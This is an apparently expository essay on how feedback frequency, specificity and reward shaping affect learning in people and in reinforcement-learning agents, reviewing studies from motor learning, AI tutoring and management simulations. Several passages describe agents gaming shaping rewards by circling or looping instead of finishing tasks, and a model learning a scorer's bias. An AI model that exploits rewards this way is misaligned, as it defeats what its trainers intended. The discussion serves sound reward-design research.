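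A separate, preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found 74 eligible articles but could get usable data from only 37 studies with 1,145 people, even after writing to authors and measuring published graphs. The benefit of less frequent feedback was 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. This increase was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = 0.47). That p-value implies a 95% interval for the increase of very roughly −0.26 to +0.56, so the data are compatible with a large reversal, no reversal, or a modest effect in the opposite direction.

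These results don't rule out an effect of frequency, because most of the experiments were too small to detect one reliably. McKay and colleagues, whose analysis covers 75 comparisons averaging about 30 people each, call the literature severely underpowered. If the true benefit were 0.21, an experiment with 15 people per group would have less than a one in ten chance of reaching significance, and the measured benefit would have to be at least about 0.75. An 80% chance would require about 360 people per group. When a field runs small experiments and publishes mainly the significant results, it will report some large effects whether the true effect is small or zero.

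Newer work has the same problem. Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, had 60 young adults balance on a seesaw with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of practice trials. They chose their sample size by assuming an effect of 1.3, about six times the pooled estimate. Only the 67% group improved significantly from the test before training to the test a day later, and the 100% group got worse overnight. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues take this as support for the guidance hypothesis. However, no two groups differed significantly at any test, and the groups showed no sign of differing when people had to balance in a new direction.

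### When more feedback wins

Fujii and colleagues set out to confirm the guidance hypothesis and found the opposite. Twenty people wearing eye masks learned an unusual reaching movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder as their joint angles moved further from the intended pattern. Half of the participants heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and the others heard it on every second attempt. When they repeated the movement without the tone, immediately afterwards and the next day, the group that had always heard it was significantly closer to the pattern. Its movements were also no more variable than the other group's, contrary to the claim about needless corrections. With ten people per group, this experiment is as small as most of those that support the guidance hypothesis. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*,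 reported a similar advantage for slalom movements on a ski simulator.

A likely explanation is that the blindfolded learners could feel where their arm was, but only the tone indicated whether it was in the right place. Feedback can make people neglect their own error detection only if they could have detected the error without it, and in Fujii's task participants first had to learn what counted as an error.

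Only a fairly modest version of the guidance hypothesis survives. There is no good evidence that giving less feedback generally improves learning. It also doesn't seem to do much harm, and Marschall and colleagues conclude that instructors need not comment on every attempt. Dependence is most plausible when the help replaces something the learner could do and will later have to do alone, as physical guidance does.

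A policy trained with GRPO can't rely on its scores in this way, because they aren't part of its input when it generates a response. The nearest equivalent to a learner's dependence would be a model trained with hints in its prompt and later run without them.

### Practising with an AI tutor

Chatbots can comment on every step of a student's work at little cost, so schools now face the same question on a large scale. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised mathematics. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints and had instructions designed to protect learning.

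Students scored 48% higher in practice with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than students who had neither. A student who would have scored 30 out of 100 alone would score about 44 with GPT Base and 68 with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had access, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group.

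Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. But that group's result reflects access to answers as well as detailed feedback, because students could ask for the solution, and a student who copies an answer gets very little practice. (The same worry applies when a model learns from a teacher that has seen the answer.) GPT Tutor is closer to a test of elaborated feedback. Practice scores in that group more than doubled and exam scores barely moved, so the detailed help did no lasting harm and apparently not much lasting good.

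Unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they then took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. AI barely improved the essays they wrote with it, but the ones they wrote without it a week later were better in style and relevance. These later gains were larger for students who had used AI to explain concepts than for those who had used it to write text.

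The task may explain much of the difference from GPT Base. Reading an explanation of a new topic teaches people something they can use in the test, whereas a student who is given the answer to an equation doesn't practice solving it, which is the skill the exam measures.

The evidence is also mixed on whether tutors should hold back answers and give hints. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) randomly assigned 199 people to either direct AI feedback or feedback that began with encouragement and hints before revealing the answer. People found the gradual version more encouraging and more supportive of their independence, and they engaged with it slightly more, but they learned significantly less from it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), an AI tutor for school mathematics showed its most promising results when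 students also had to get three answers in a row right. The gains on the delayed test were only marginally significant, and mostly on material that students had practised.

### Judging one's own work first

*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison of ways to give AI feedback, a field experiment with 1,176 first-year science students in 48 course sections at four universities. Ates randomly assigned each section to one of four feedback designs. Over ten weeks, students wrote three short scientific arguments and revised each one after feedback. The AI, which ran on GPT-5, pointed out strengths, missing evidence and unsupported claims, but was told not to rewrite the text. In the last week, students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision and without AI.

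Raters scored drafts and the final test on the same scale from 4 to 16:

| Feedback design | Gain from draft to revision | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI comments | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then AI comments | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, classmates' comments, AI comments and a memo explaining the revision | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who got only AI comments improved their drafts more than students who got only classmates' comments, but came last on the later test. They scored 0.36 points below the classmates' group, which was not a statistically significant difference, so the experiment shows that the advantage of AI comments disappeared, but not that the comments did harm. The classmates' group had also practised reviewing other people's arguments, which may have prepared them to judge their own.

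The comparison between AI comments with and without self-evaluation bears most directly on the guidance hypothesis. Both groups used the same AI system with the same instructions. The only planned difference in their feedback routine was that one group first had to judge its own draft against the marking criteria. That group scored 1.15 points (0.39 standard deviations) higher on the later test. In an exploratory analysis, the disadvantage of AI comments alone was greater for students who started out less skilled at using feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro had similarly asked some people learning movements to estimate their own errors, and found some support for a link between error detection and retention.

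Students who evaluated themselves first also used the comments more, planned their revisions more, and monitored them more. In Ates's statistical model, these differences account for a little under half of the advantage on the later test. But self-evaluation took extra time and effort, and Ates cautions that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of self-evaluation from the benefit of working longer.

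*Benefit or Bottleneck?* suggests that this caution is justified. In its experiment, people practising Python programming got the same AI feedback, either alone or with prompts to explain it to themselves. The prompts doubled the time spent on feedback, cut practice by 40% and improved no measure of performance. People without the prompts did better at the end of the session and had a small, non-significant lead on a transfer test. Ates's students all completed the same three assignments, so self-evaluation did not reduce their practice as the prompts did for the Python learners. Asking learners to find their own errors may therefore help only if they still get enough practice.

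## Specific feedback, exploration and transfer

Feedback also affects which situations a learner practises. A learner who is told what to do next has little reason to try anything else. They make fewer mistakes, so they rarely learn what follows one or how to recover. They also do less reasoning, because they are given the diagnosis along with the correction. These losses aren't visible while the feedback continues, but they can show up later, in a situation the learner had always avoided by following it.

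Too little exploration is a different problem from dependence, which hurts learners when they lose a signal they relied on. Learners who have explored too little may do well without comments until conditions change and they need experience they never got.

### Running a simulated factory

Jodi Goodman, Robert Wood and colleagues tested this idea with computer simulations of management. *Errors, Feedback, Learning and Performance* (Gardner and Wood, 2009) describes one such simulation. A trainee runs a team of five workers through twelve weekly orders. For each order, the trainee gives every worker a job and sets that worker's goal, instructions and rewards. The computer then calculates how long the team takes.

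Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, argued that specific feedback helps at first but undermines the learning people need to work more independently later. Their results support only part of this. More specific feedback improved practice performance and reduced exploration, and the improvement disappeared with time and when the task changed. But the results do not show that people given more specific feedback ended up performing worse than the others. Goodman and colleagues suggest that the groups may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways.

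The clearest evidence of harm comes from a second experiment, which separated the parts of the task. *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning* (Goodman and Wood, 2004) found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond to good performance but made them worse at learning how to respond to poor performance. The analysis tied practice opportunities to the benefit but not to the harm. This weakens a natural explanation for the harm, which is that good advice keeps a team out of trouble and so gives trainees less practice at rescuing one.

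A loss on one part of a task can easily hide in an average. Suppose people trained with specific or vague feedback make good decisions at these invented rates:

| Later test | Specific feedback | Vague feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Team is doing well | 80% | 65% |
| Team is doing badly | 50% | 65% |
| Half of each | 65% | 65% |
| Four in five teams doing badly | 56% | 65% |

On a test with an even mix of struggling and successful teams, specific feedback would appear to make no lasting difference. The same training would look harmful if most of the teams were struggling, and helpful if most were successful. So "no difference on transfer" can mean that the feedback had no effect, or that a gain and a loss cancelled out.

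*Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training* (Goodman, Wood and Chen, 2011) reports an experiment in which 48 trainees thought aloud while they ran a simulation called Furniture Factory. Trainees with less specific feedback did more explicit reasoning and met more of the difficult conditions. Explicit reasoning and exposure to difficult conditions interacted in their effect on transfer, which makes sense, since meeting a hard case teaches little to someone who doesn't think about it. The groups again differed in what they learned about the task, and the experiment doesn't show that one of them learned less overall. The sample is also small for a model with this many parts. Thinking aloud may itself lead people to reason more than they otherwise would, although everyone in the experiment did it.

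Together, the three experiments are good evidence that specific feedback changes what people learn, but much weaker evidence that it reduces how much they learn overall.

### Exploration is useful only if the learner can interpret it

If specific feedback reduces exploration, it matters whether that exploration was useful. Gardner and Wood tested this with 48 students in three groups. All three groups learned how long each order had taken, for example 144% of the standard time. One group also learned which types of decision had hurt performance the most, such as job assignments. Another got all this information and the correct decisions, such as which job a worker named Joe should have had.

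Gardner and Wood counted a change as systematic if the student altered only one thing about a worker, so that any effect had a clear cause. Changing several things about the same worker at once was unsystematic. In the last six orders, the results were as follows:

| | Result only | Result and location of errors | Result, location and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (standard = 100) | 95 | 91 | 109 |
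| Systematic changes | 8.8 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Unsystematic changes | 40.8 | 40.1 | 25.4 |
| Quiz on the rules of the task (out of 24) | 15.8 | 15.1 | 16.2 |

Corrections reduced unsystematic exploration. Students who made many unsystematic changes tended to perform worse and score lower on the quiz. Gardner and Wood also cite both 2004 experiments as evidence that specific feedback makes exploration more systematic, so "less exploration" is too crude a description of what went wrong in those experiments.

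Although students with corrections managed the team much better, scores on the quiz about its rules did not differ significantly between groups. Scores were poor in every group, given that guessing on the true-or-false questions would score 12. With 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It also did not test performance without the feedback.

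The measure of systematic exploration can also count following instructions as exploring. If a student reads that Joe should have had the scheduling job and then moves him there, the student has changed one thing about one worker, which counts as a systematic test. The higher score in the group with corrections may therefore be due to students following the corrections as much as to their curiosity.

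In a second experiment, Gardner and Wood encouraged half of 75 students to see errors as a natural part of learning, and told the rest that errors interrupt it. Encouragement hurt students whose feedback showed only where their errors were. The group with this combination performed at 86% of standard in the last six orders, while the other three groups were between 101% and 106%. It also made more unsystematic changes and did worst on the quiz. Withholding answers and telling people to experiment can therefore be worse than giving the answers, at least when the task is too complex for people to tell what caused what.

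### Where the error is, without the answer

Knowing the location of errors barely helped in the factory, but in another task it was the best feedback. In *Feedback Effects in the Acquisition of a Hierarchical Skill* (Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson, 2002), 94 students worked out the pattern in a series of letters and continued it from a different starting letter. The continuation was 15 letters long and fell into groups of four. Some students saw "wrong" under individual wrong letters, and others saw it under any group that contained a mistake. Two more conditions used the word "correct" in the same way. The computer gave only 75% of the messages that were due, to imitate the patchy feedback of real life.

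Marking individual wrong letters led to the best results during practice, on a test without feedback, and on a transfer test with another starting letter. Marking whole groups as wrong led to the worst results on all three. In this case, the advantage of more specific error feedback did not reverse after practice.

This probably differs from the factory in how far the feedback narrowed the search. A mark under one letter shows exactly where the mistake is. In the factory, each order involved twenty decisions, four for each of five workers, so learning that two types of decision were at fault still left ten decisions to check. But the mark doesn't show which letter belongs there, so the student still has to find it, and the best way to do that is to understand the pattern. If the mechanism behind the Goodman experiments is right, this is the safest kind of specific feedback, because it removes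 the search for the error and leaves the search for the solution. However, the transfer test was fairly similar to the practice task, and a less similar one might have given a different result.

Applying the word "correct" to a single letter or to a group made no significant difference. The asymmetry arises because "correct" for a group means that all four letters are right, while "wrong" means only that at least one is not. Ohlsson (2003), in *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, goes further and recommends giving positive feedback on whole sequences and negative feedback on single actions.

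An outcome reward has a similar asymmetry when the checker is reliable. A correct final answer usually means most of the steps were sound, while a wrong one gives very little indication of which step failed. Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson mention that their earlier computer simulation could fail to learn for this reason. Its overall goal was correct, but mistakes in the details kept producing negative feedback that counted against the goal, which never recovered. On this evidence, the case for grading individual steps is strongest for failed attempts.

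### What the learner already knows

The same feedback can help one learner and hold back another. In *The effects of feedback during exploratory mathematics problem solving* (2012), Fyfe, Rittle-Johnson and DeCaro gave second- and third-graders twelve problems of an unfamiliar kind, such as 3 + 5 + 6 = ? + 6. Children often add everything on the left and write 14, because they read the equals sign as an instruction to calculate. After each problem, the children got feedback on their answer, on their strategy, or none. They all then had a short lesson on the idea behind the problems.

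In both experiments by Fyfe and colleagues, children who began without a correct strategy learned more if they received feedback. Feedback harmed the children who already knew a correct strategy. They learned less than similar children who received none.

Children who know a strategy may also differ from their classmates in other ways, such as confidence, which could have explained why feedback affected them differently. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) addressed this by teaching a correct strategy to randomly chosen children before practice. Feedback then helped the children who had not been taught the strategy and harmed those who had. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson connect this result with a broader pattern, in which teaching techniques that work for people who know little lose their benefit for people who know more.

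This result does not fit well with the explanation based on exploration. Feedback on the answer included the correct answer but not a method for solving the problem, so children still had to find one themselves. Perhaps the feedback disrupted children who were already approaching the problem correctly, or shifted their attention from the problem to how well they were doing, as feedback intervention theory predicts.

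The effect of feedback specificity depends on learners' motivation as well as their knowledge. Davis (2005), in *The Interactive Effects of Goal Orientation and Feedback Specificity on Task Performance*, put 90 management students through a simulation with low, moderate or high feedback specificity. According to Shute, highly specific feedback was better for students with a low learning orientation, meaning those with less desire to master the task. This may be because keen students look for explanations even when nobody offers one.

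### The assistance dilemma

People who build tutoring software face this problem at every step of every exercise, when they must decide whether the program should help the student or hold back. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called this the assistance dilemma. Help saves time and keeps a beginner from getting stuck or practising a mistake, but it also spares the student some of the work that would have taught them something. Without help, the student has to do that work, if they can.

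A toy calculation shows why the right choice changes as people learn. Suppose that solving a problem alone teaches a student one unit, solving it with help teaches half a unit, and failing teaches nothing. The chances of success are invented too:

| | Chance of success alone | Chance with help | Expected learning alone | Expected learning with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
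| More experienced student | 70% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.48 |

With help, the beginner learns more than four times as much, and the experienced student learns about a third less. Given these numbers, help stops being worthwhile once a student can solve just under half of the problems alone.

The dilemma is hard in practice because nobody knows the true value of a success with help, which the calculation assumes is half a unit. It may be close to zero if the help gives away the whole solution, or more than the value of an unaided success if the help is a good explanation of something the student could never have worked out. Failures can also teach something, especially when a lesson follows, as it did for the children in Fyfe's experiments. The calculation therefore supports reducing help as students improve, but doesn't show when to do so.

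Models have a version of the exposure problem. A model that trains on its own rollouts practises only in the situations its current policy leads to. If fine-grained rewards quickly make one route dominant, the model will encounter the others less and less, including the mistakes it would need to recover from. This narrowing happens from one update to the next, whereas for a trainee it happens in the middle of an attempt. A later worry about token-by-token teaching is that it makes a model's solutions less diverse.

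### Frequent feedback on noisy results

In the experiments so far, feedback reflected what the learner had done. When it also reflects luck, as it often does, frequent feedback has a further disadvantage. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009, *Is timely information always better?*) found in four experiments on managing stock that people performed worse with more frequent feedback when demand was random.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first experiment, in which 76 students played shopkeepers selling a perishable product in two games of 30 days each. They placed orders daily, twice a week or weekly. After each period, they saw the demand and their profit, and any unsold stock was lost. Students who ordered daily earned less than the others, especially when demand varied a lot. All the students saw the same daily sales figures, but those who got them one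 at a time seemed to give too much weight to the day before.

The harm here was immediate, whereas most studies in this field find that feedback helps while it is present and does harm only afterwards, if at all. Students who received reports more often also had to make decisions more often, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two caused the harm. *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (Bolton and Katok, 2008) found that people ordered better when they had to commit to the same order for ten rounds, which suggests that being able to react is at least part of the problem. Lurie also points to online stock traders, who according to earlier research trade more often in response to price movements that may be random (Georgia Tech, *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making*).

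Suppose two bakers each face demand that averages 100 loaves a day but varies at random. Last week each could have sold 130, 85, 110, 75 and 100 loaves. One baker bakes as many loaves each day as customers wanted the day before. The other adjusts only once a week and bakes the previous week's daily average, which was 100.

| Day | Demand | Daily adjuster bakes | Loaves over or short | Weekly adjuster bakes | Loaves over or short |
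|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 120 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 105 | 120 | 15 | 100 | 5 |
| Thursday | 80 | 105 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| Friday | 105 | 80 | 25 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | | | 105 | | 60 |

The daily adjuster is wrong by 105 loaves over the week and the weekly adjuster by 60. These particular numbers are kind to the weekly adjuster, because last week's average happened to be exactly right. In general, if demand has a standard deviation of σ and the baker uses the average of the last n days, the error has a standard deviation of

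σ × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 comes from the randomness of the coming day, which nobody can avoid, and the 1/n comes from the randomness left in the average. Copying the previous day means n = 1, which gives the same √2 increase as correcting a movement by the full size of the last error. With σ = 20, averaging five days reduces the error from about 28 loaves to 22. A baker who knew the true average would still have an error of 20, so averaging five days removes more than three quarters of the avoidable error.

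Averaging is a mistake when underlying demand has really changed. If a new housing estate opens on Monday and average demand jumps to 150, the daily adjuster is far behind for one day and the weekly adjuster for five. The advantage of waiting depends on how much of the variation is noise, which is why Lurie and Swaminathan limit their conclusion to noisy environments.

Looking at the results less often isn't necessary either. A baker who checks sales every day but moves production only a fifth of the way towards the latest figure has a long-run error of about 21 loaves, slightly less than with the five-day average. Daily information did harm only because the baker changed the whole order in response to a single day, which people find hard to resist.

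Model training already uses both remedies. Each update averages over many rollouts, and a small learning rate limits how far any one update can move the policy. Noisy step scores can therefore slow training without pushing the policy in the wrong direction, provided their errors are random. If a scorer consistently gives too much credit to long explanations, averaging a thousand of its scores only makes the model more certain to learn to prefer them.

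## Extra rewards that change which behaviour is best

An extra reward can mislead a learner even if it is accurate. In some tasks, a beginner acting at random almost never earns the original reward, and so has almost nothing to learn from. Designers often add rewards for signs of progress, such as getting closer to a target, to guide the learner towards the original reward. This is called reward shaping. But training adds all the rewards together, and sometimes the learner can earn more from signs of progress than from finishing the task. The extra rewards have then changed which behaviour is best, and further training reinforces the wrong behaviour instead of correcting it.

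### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The program earned reward for about half of each lap, while heading towards the goal, and was not punished for the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function favoured this circling.

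In a smaller example, a learner starts five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and has at most 40 steps. The designer adds 0.1 for every step closer to the goal and subtracts nothing for steps away.

| Behaviour | Steps closer | Steps away | Goal | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shuttle back and forth for all 40 steps | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
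| Shuttle, then reach the goal at step 39 | 22 | 17 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Going straight to the goal now earns the lowest total reward of the three. If these were the three rollouts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.03, −0.33 and +1.36, so training would make the direct route less likely. With the goal reward alone, the advantages would be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71.

Shrinking the bonus solves only part of the problem. With a bonus of b per step closer, going straight earns 1 + 5b and shuttling throughout earns 20b, so going straight is better when b is below 1/15. But shuttling and then finishing earns 1 + 22b, which beats going straight for any positive b. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, a small enough bonus is harmless, but how small depends on the task.

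### Rewards that cancel out

The obvious repair is to charge as much for a step away as the learner earns for a step closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

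F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count γ times as much for each step that it comes later. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. For an attempt that ends after T steps, what remains is

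γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gains the same amount, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

In the example, suppose Φ = −0.1 × distance to the goal, and γ = 1. The starting potential is −0.5, so every attempt gets exactly 0.5 extra:

| Behaviour | Goal | Shaping | Total |
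|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shuttle back and forth for all 40 steps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuttle, then reach the goal at step 39 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The learner that shuttles for all 40 steps gets its 0.5 because the potential jumps to zero when time runs out. Without discounting, finishing early and late earn the same total, as they did under the goal reward alone. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 0.96 after five steps and 0.68 after 39. Shaping adds 0.5 to both, so finishing early is better by the same margin as without shaping.

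The same argument applies to each decision separately. Q*(s, a) is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Klassen derives that potential-based shaping lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. The result also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

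The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The potential stays fixed. If a state has a potential of 0.3 when the learner enters and 0.1 when it leaves, the learner keeps about 0.2 from each visit.
- The shaping uses the same discount factor as the training. Leaving γ out of F adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step, which pays the learner to linger in states with positive potential.
- The potential is zero at every state where an attempt can end. Otherwise a dead end with a potential of 2 would beat a goal worth 1.

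Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the reward is sure to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus that breaks the rule may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. For example, if a checker accepts solutions in which two mistakes cancel out, shaping will preserve the incentive to write them.

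Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies every condition and has no effect. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) therefore treats invariance (whether a reward preserves the best policy) and informativeness (whether it helps the agent learn) as separate properties.

The most informative potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the most reward a learner can expect from there. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so a learner would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew all those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal.

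Some learners keep a table of how good each action is and correct it with experience. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for these learners, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting with the potential already written into the table. This explains the guarantee, because the potential is only a first guess that enough experience will correct. But a bad guess can mislead the learner for a long time, and training may stop before it recovers. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even adding a constant to the potential can change how well shaping works, although the differences in potential between states stay the same.

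With GRPO, potential-based shaping can have no effect at all. All the rollouts in a group start from the same problem, so they all get the same extra total (with γ = 1), and the extra amount disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In the example, the advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71 with or without it. Shaping can make a difference only if training also assigns different credits within a rollout. The changes in the chance of success in the earlier coat problem do this, and they telescope too. They add up to the final result minus the starting chance, or 0 − 0.25, however many detours the solution takes. (Whether such progress rewards help on hard problems is a separate question.)

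### A safe reward that leads into lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the course of learning can change even when the best policy stays the same. They trained agents to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one, through a single opening in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The agents had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares, while the program calculated the extra rewards from the complete map.

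They compared two potentials. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. As a control, some agents earned a bonus for getting closer in a straight line and paid nothing for retreating, like the learner in the example above. Each condition had ten runs. With the larger view, the results were as follows:

| Extra reward | Average success rate over training | Early attempts that ended in lava |
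|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 28.9% |
| Straight-line bonus, retreat free | 0% | 7.7% |

With the bonus with free retreat, none of the 20 runs (ten with lava and ten with an ordinary wall) learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every attempt. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. The agents rarely died in lava, presumably because they seldom reached it.

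The straight-line potential gave the same information about distance and left the best policy unchanged, but it did not significantly improve on no extra reward. It often points towards the lava or the wall instead of the opening. The shortest-path potential led agents through the opening, which they had trouble finding. Its advantage over no extra reward was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

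The deaths come from the rule that the potential must be zero where an attempt ends. The potential was negative everywhere else in this experiment, so stepping into lava cancelled the whole negative amount at once. Halfway along the route, that step earned about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a complete attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, and the goal's own reward makes reaching it better. But a beginner has rarely received that reward, so the rule made stepping into lava more attractive early on, even though it guarantees the right policy in the end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this before running the experiment.

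Shaping could also slow learning. When an ordinary wall replaced the lava and agents had the smaller view, they averaged 94% success without extra rewards and 82% with the straight-line potential, a significant difference. With the shortest-path potential, the average was 65%, because three of the ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned. All ten runs with that potential had learned when agents had the larger view.

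One possible cause was a side effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, an agent receives a tiny positive reward even for standing still. Over a long attempt these rewards add up, and in the failed runs an attempt that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than a successful one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore shifted the potential so that standing still earned a small negative reward. Two of ten runs still failed, so this can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The failures may also be partly chance, since the difference in average success between this potential and no shaping was not significant (p = 0.22). The size of the view also had no detectable effect on how much shaping helped overall.

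### Rewards written by language models

Designing a good shaping reward takes expertise, so some engineers now ask a language model to write one. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 descriptions of tasks, had it write reward functions in Python, and trained agents on them. In one task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Without extra rewards, agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. With rewards that the language model wrote in one go, they averaged 58.3%, but results varied enormously, almost entirely because of differences between the reward functions rather than luck in training.

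One of the failures is like the bicycle's. The language model had written a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to as much as a goal reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was getting the task's programming interface wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

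The language model could then revise its functions up to three times. After a short training run, a program checked for warning signs, such as a high average reward with a success rate below 20%, and sent the language model a diagnosis. Success rose to 97.6% on the key-and-door task, and from 31.2% to 86.7% on a task in which the agent had to explore a corridor.

The language model is itself a learner here, and the controls varied how specific its feedback was:

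| Feedback to the language model | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and a diagnosis of its own function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement. The specific diagnosis may have helped further, but neither difference between the last two rows was statistically significant. A diagnosis could also be wrong. In a test with only three runs, switching off the detector for suspiciously high rewards raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%, perhaps because it had been prompting changes to functions that already worked. When language models got the general advice and a complete description of the interface before their first attempt, the benefit of revising became uncertain. Across three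 models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

Extra rewards also made agents worse at some tasks. When agents had to find their way past lava, they succeeded 64.4% of the time without extra rewards, 38.2% with the first-attempt rewards and 54.4% with the revised ones. In a task with four rooms, agents did better without extra rewards than with any kind, including those written by people.

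None of these functions had to follow the potential-based rule, so they came without its guarantee. An engineer could instead ask the language model only for the potential and have fixed code calculate the differences. The agent could then never get more reward by walking in circles than by finishing, although a badly chosen potential could still slow learning or send the agent towards a wall.

### People use rewards as messages

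People also make the bicycle mistake, without intending to design a bonus. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

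Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit. One loop took the dog along part of the path, back through the garden and round to the start. The punishments for entering the garden were too small to cancel the rewards for leaving it and walking along the path, so a full lap earned +1.20 on average. Many people also rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have collected rewards by pacing back and forth.

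When asked, 35 of the 39 trainers thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use a reward to tell the learner that an action was correct. Praise is accurate in that sense every time the dog takes the right step, but it also gives the dog an incentive to repeat the step.

In a later set of experiments, 540 people trained learning programs that appeared as dogs or children. Some programs maximized reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about what the trainer wanted. One of the latter started with 2,592 possible policies and calculated which best fitted the feedback. People taught the whole task to the programs that interpreted feedback. The programs that maximized reward learned to stay on the path, but many kept collecting rewards there instead of going into the house.

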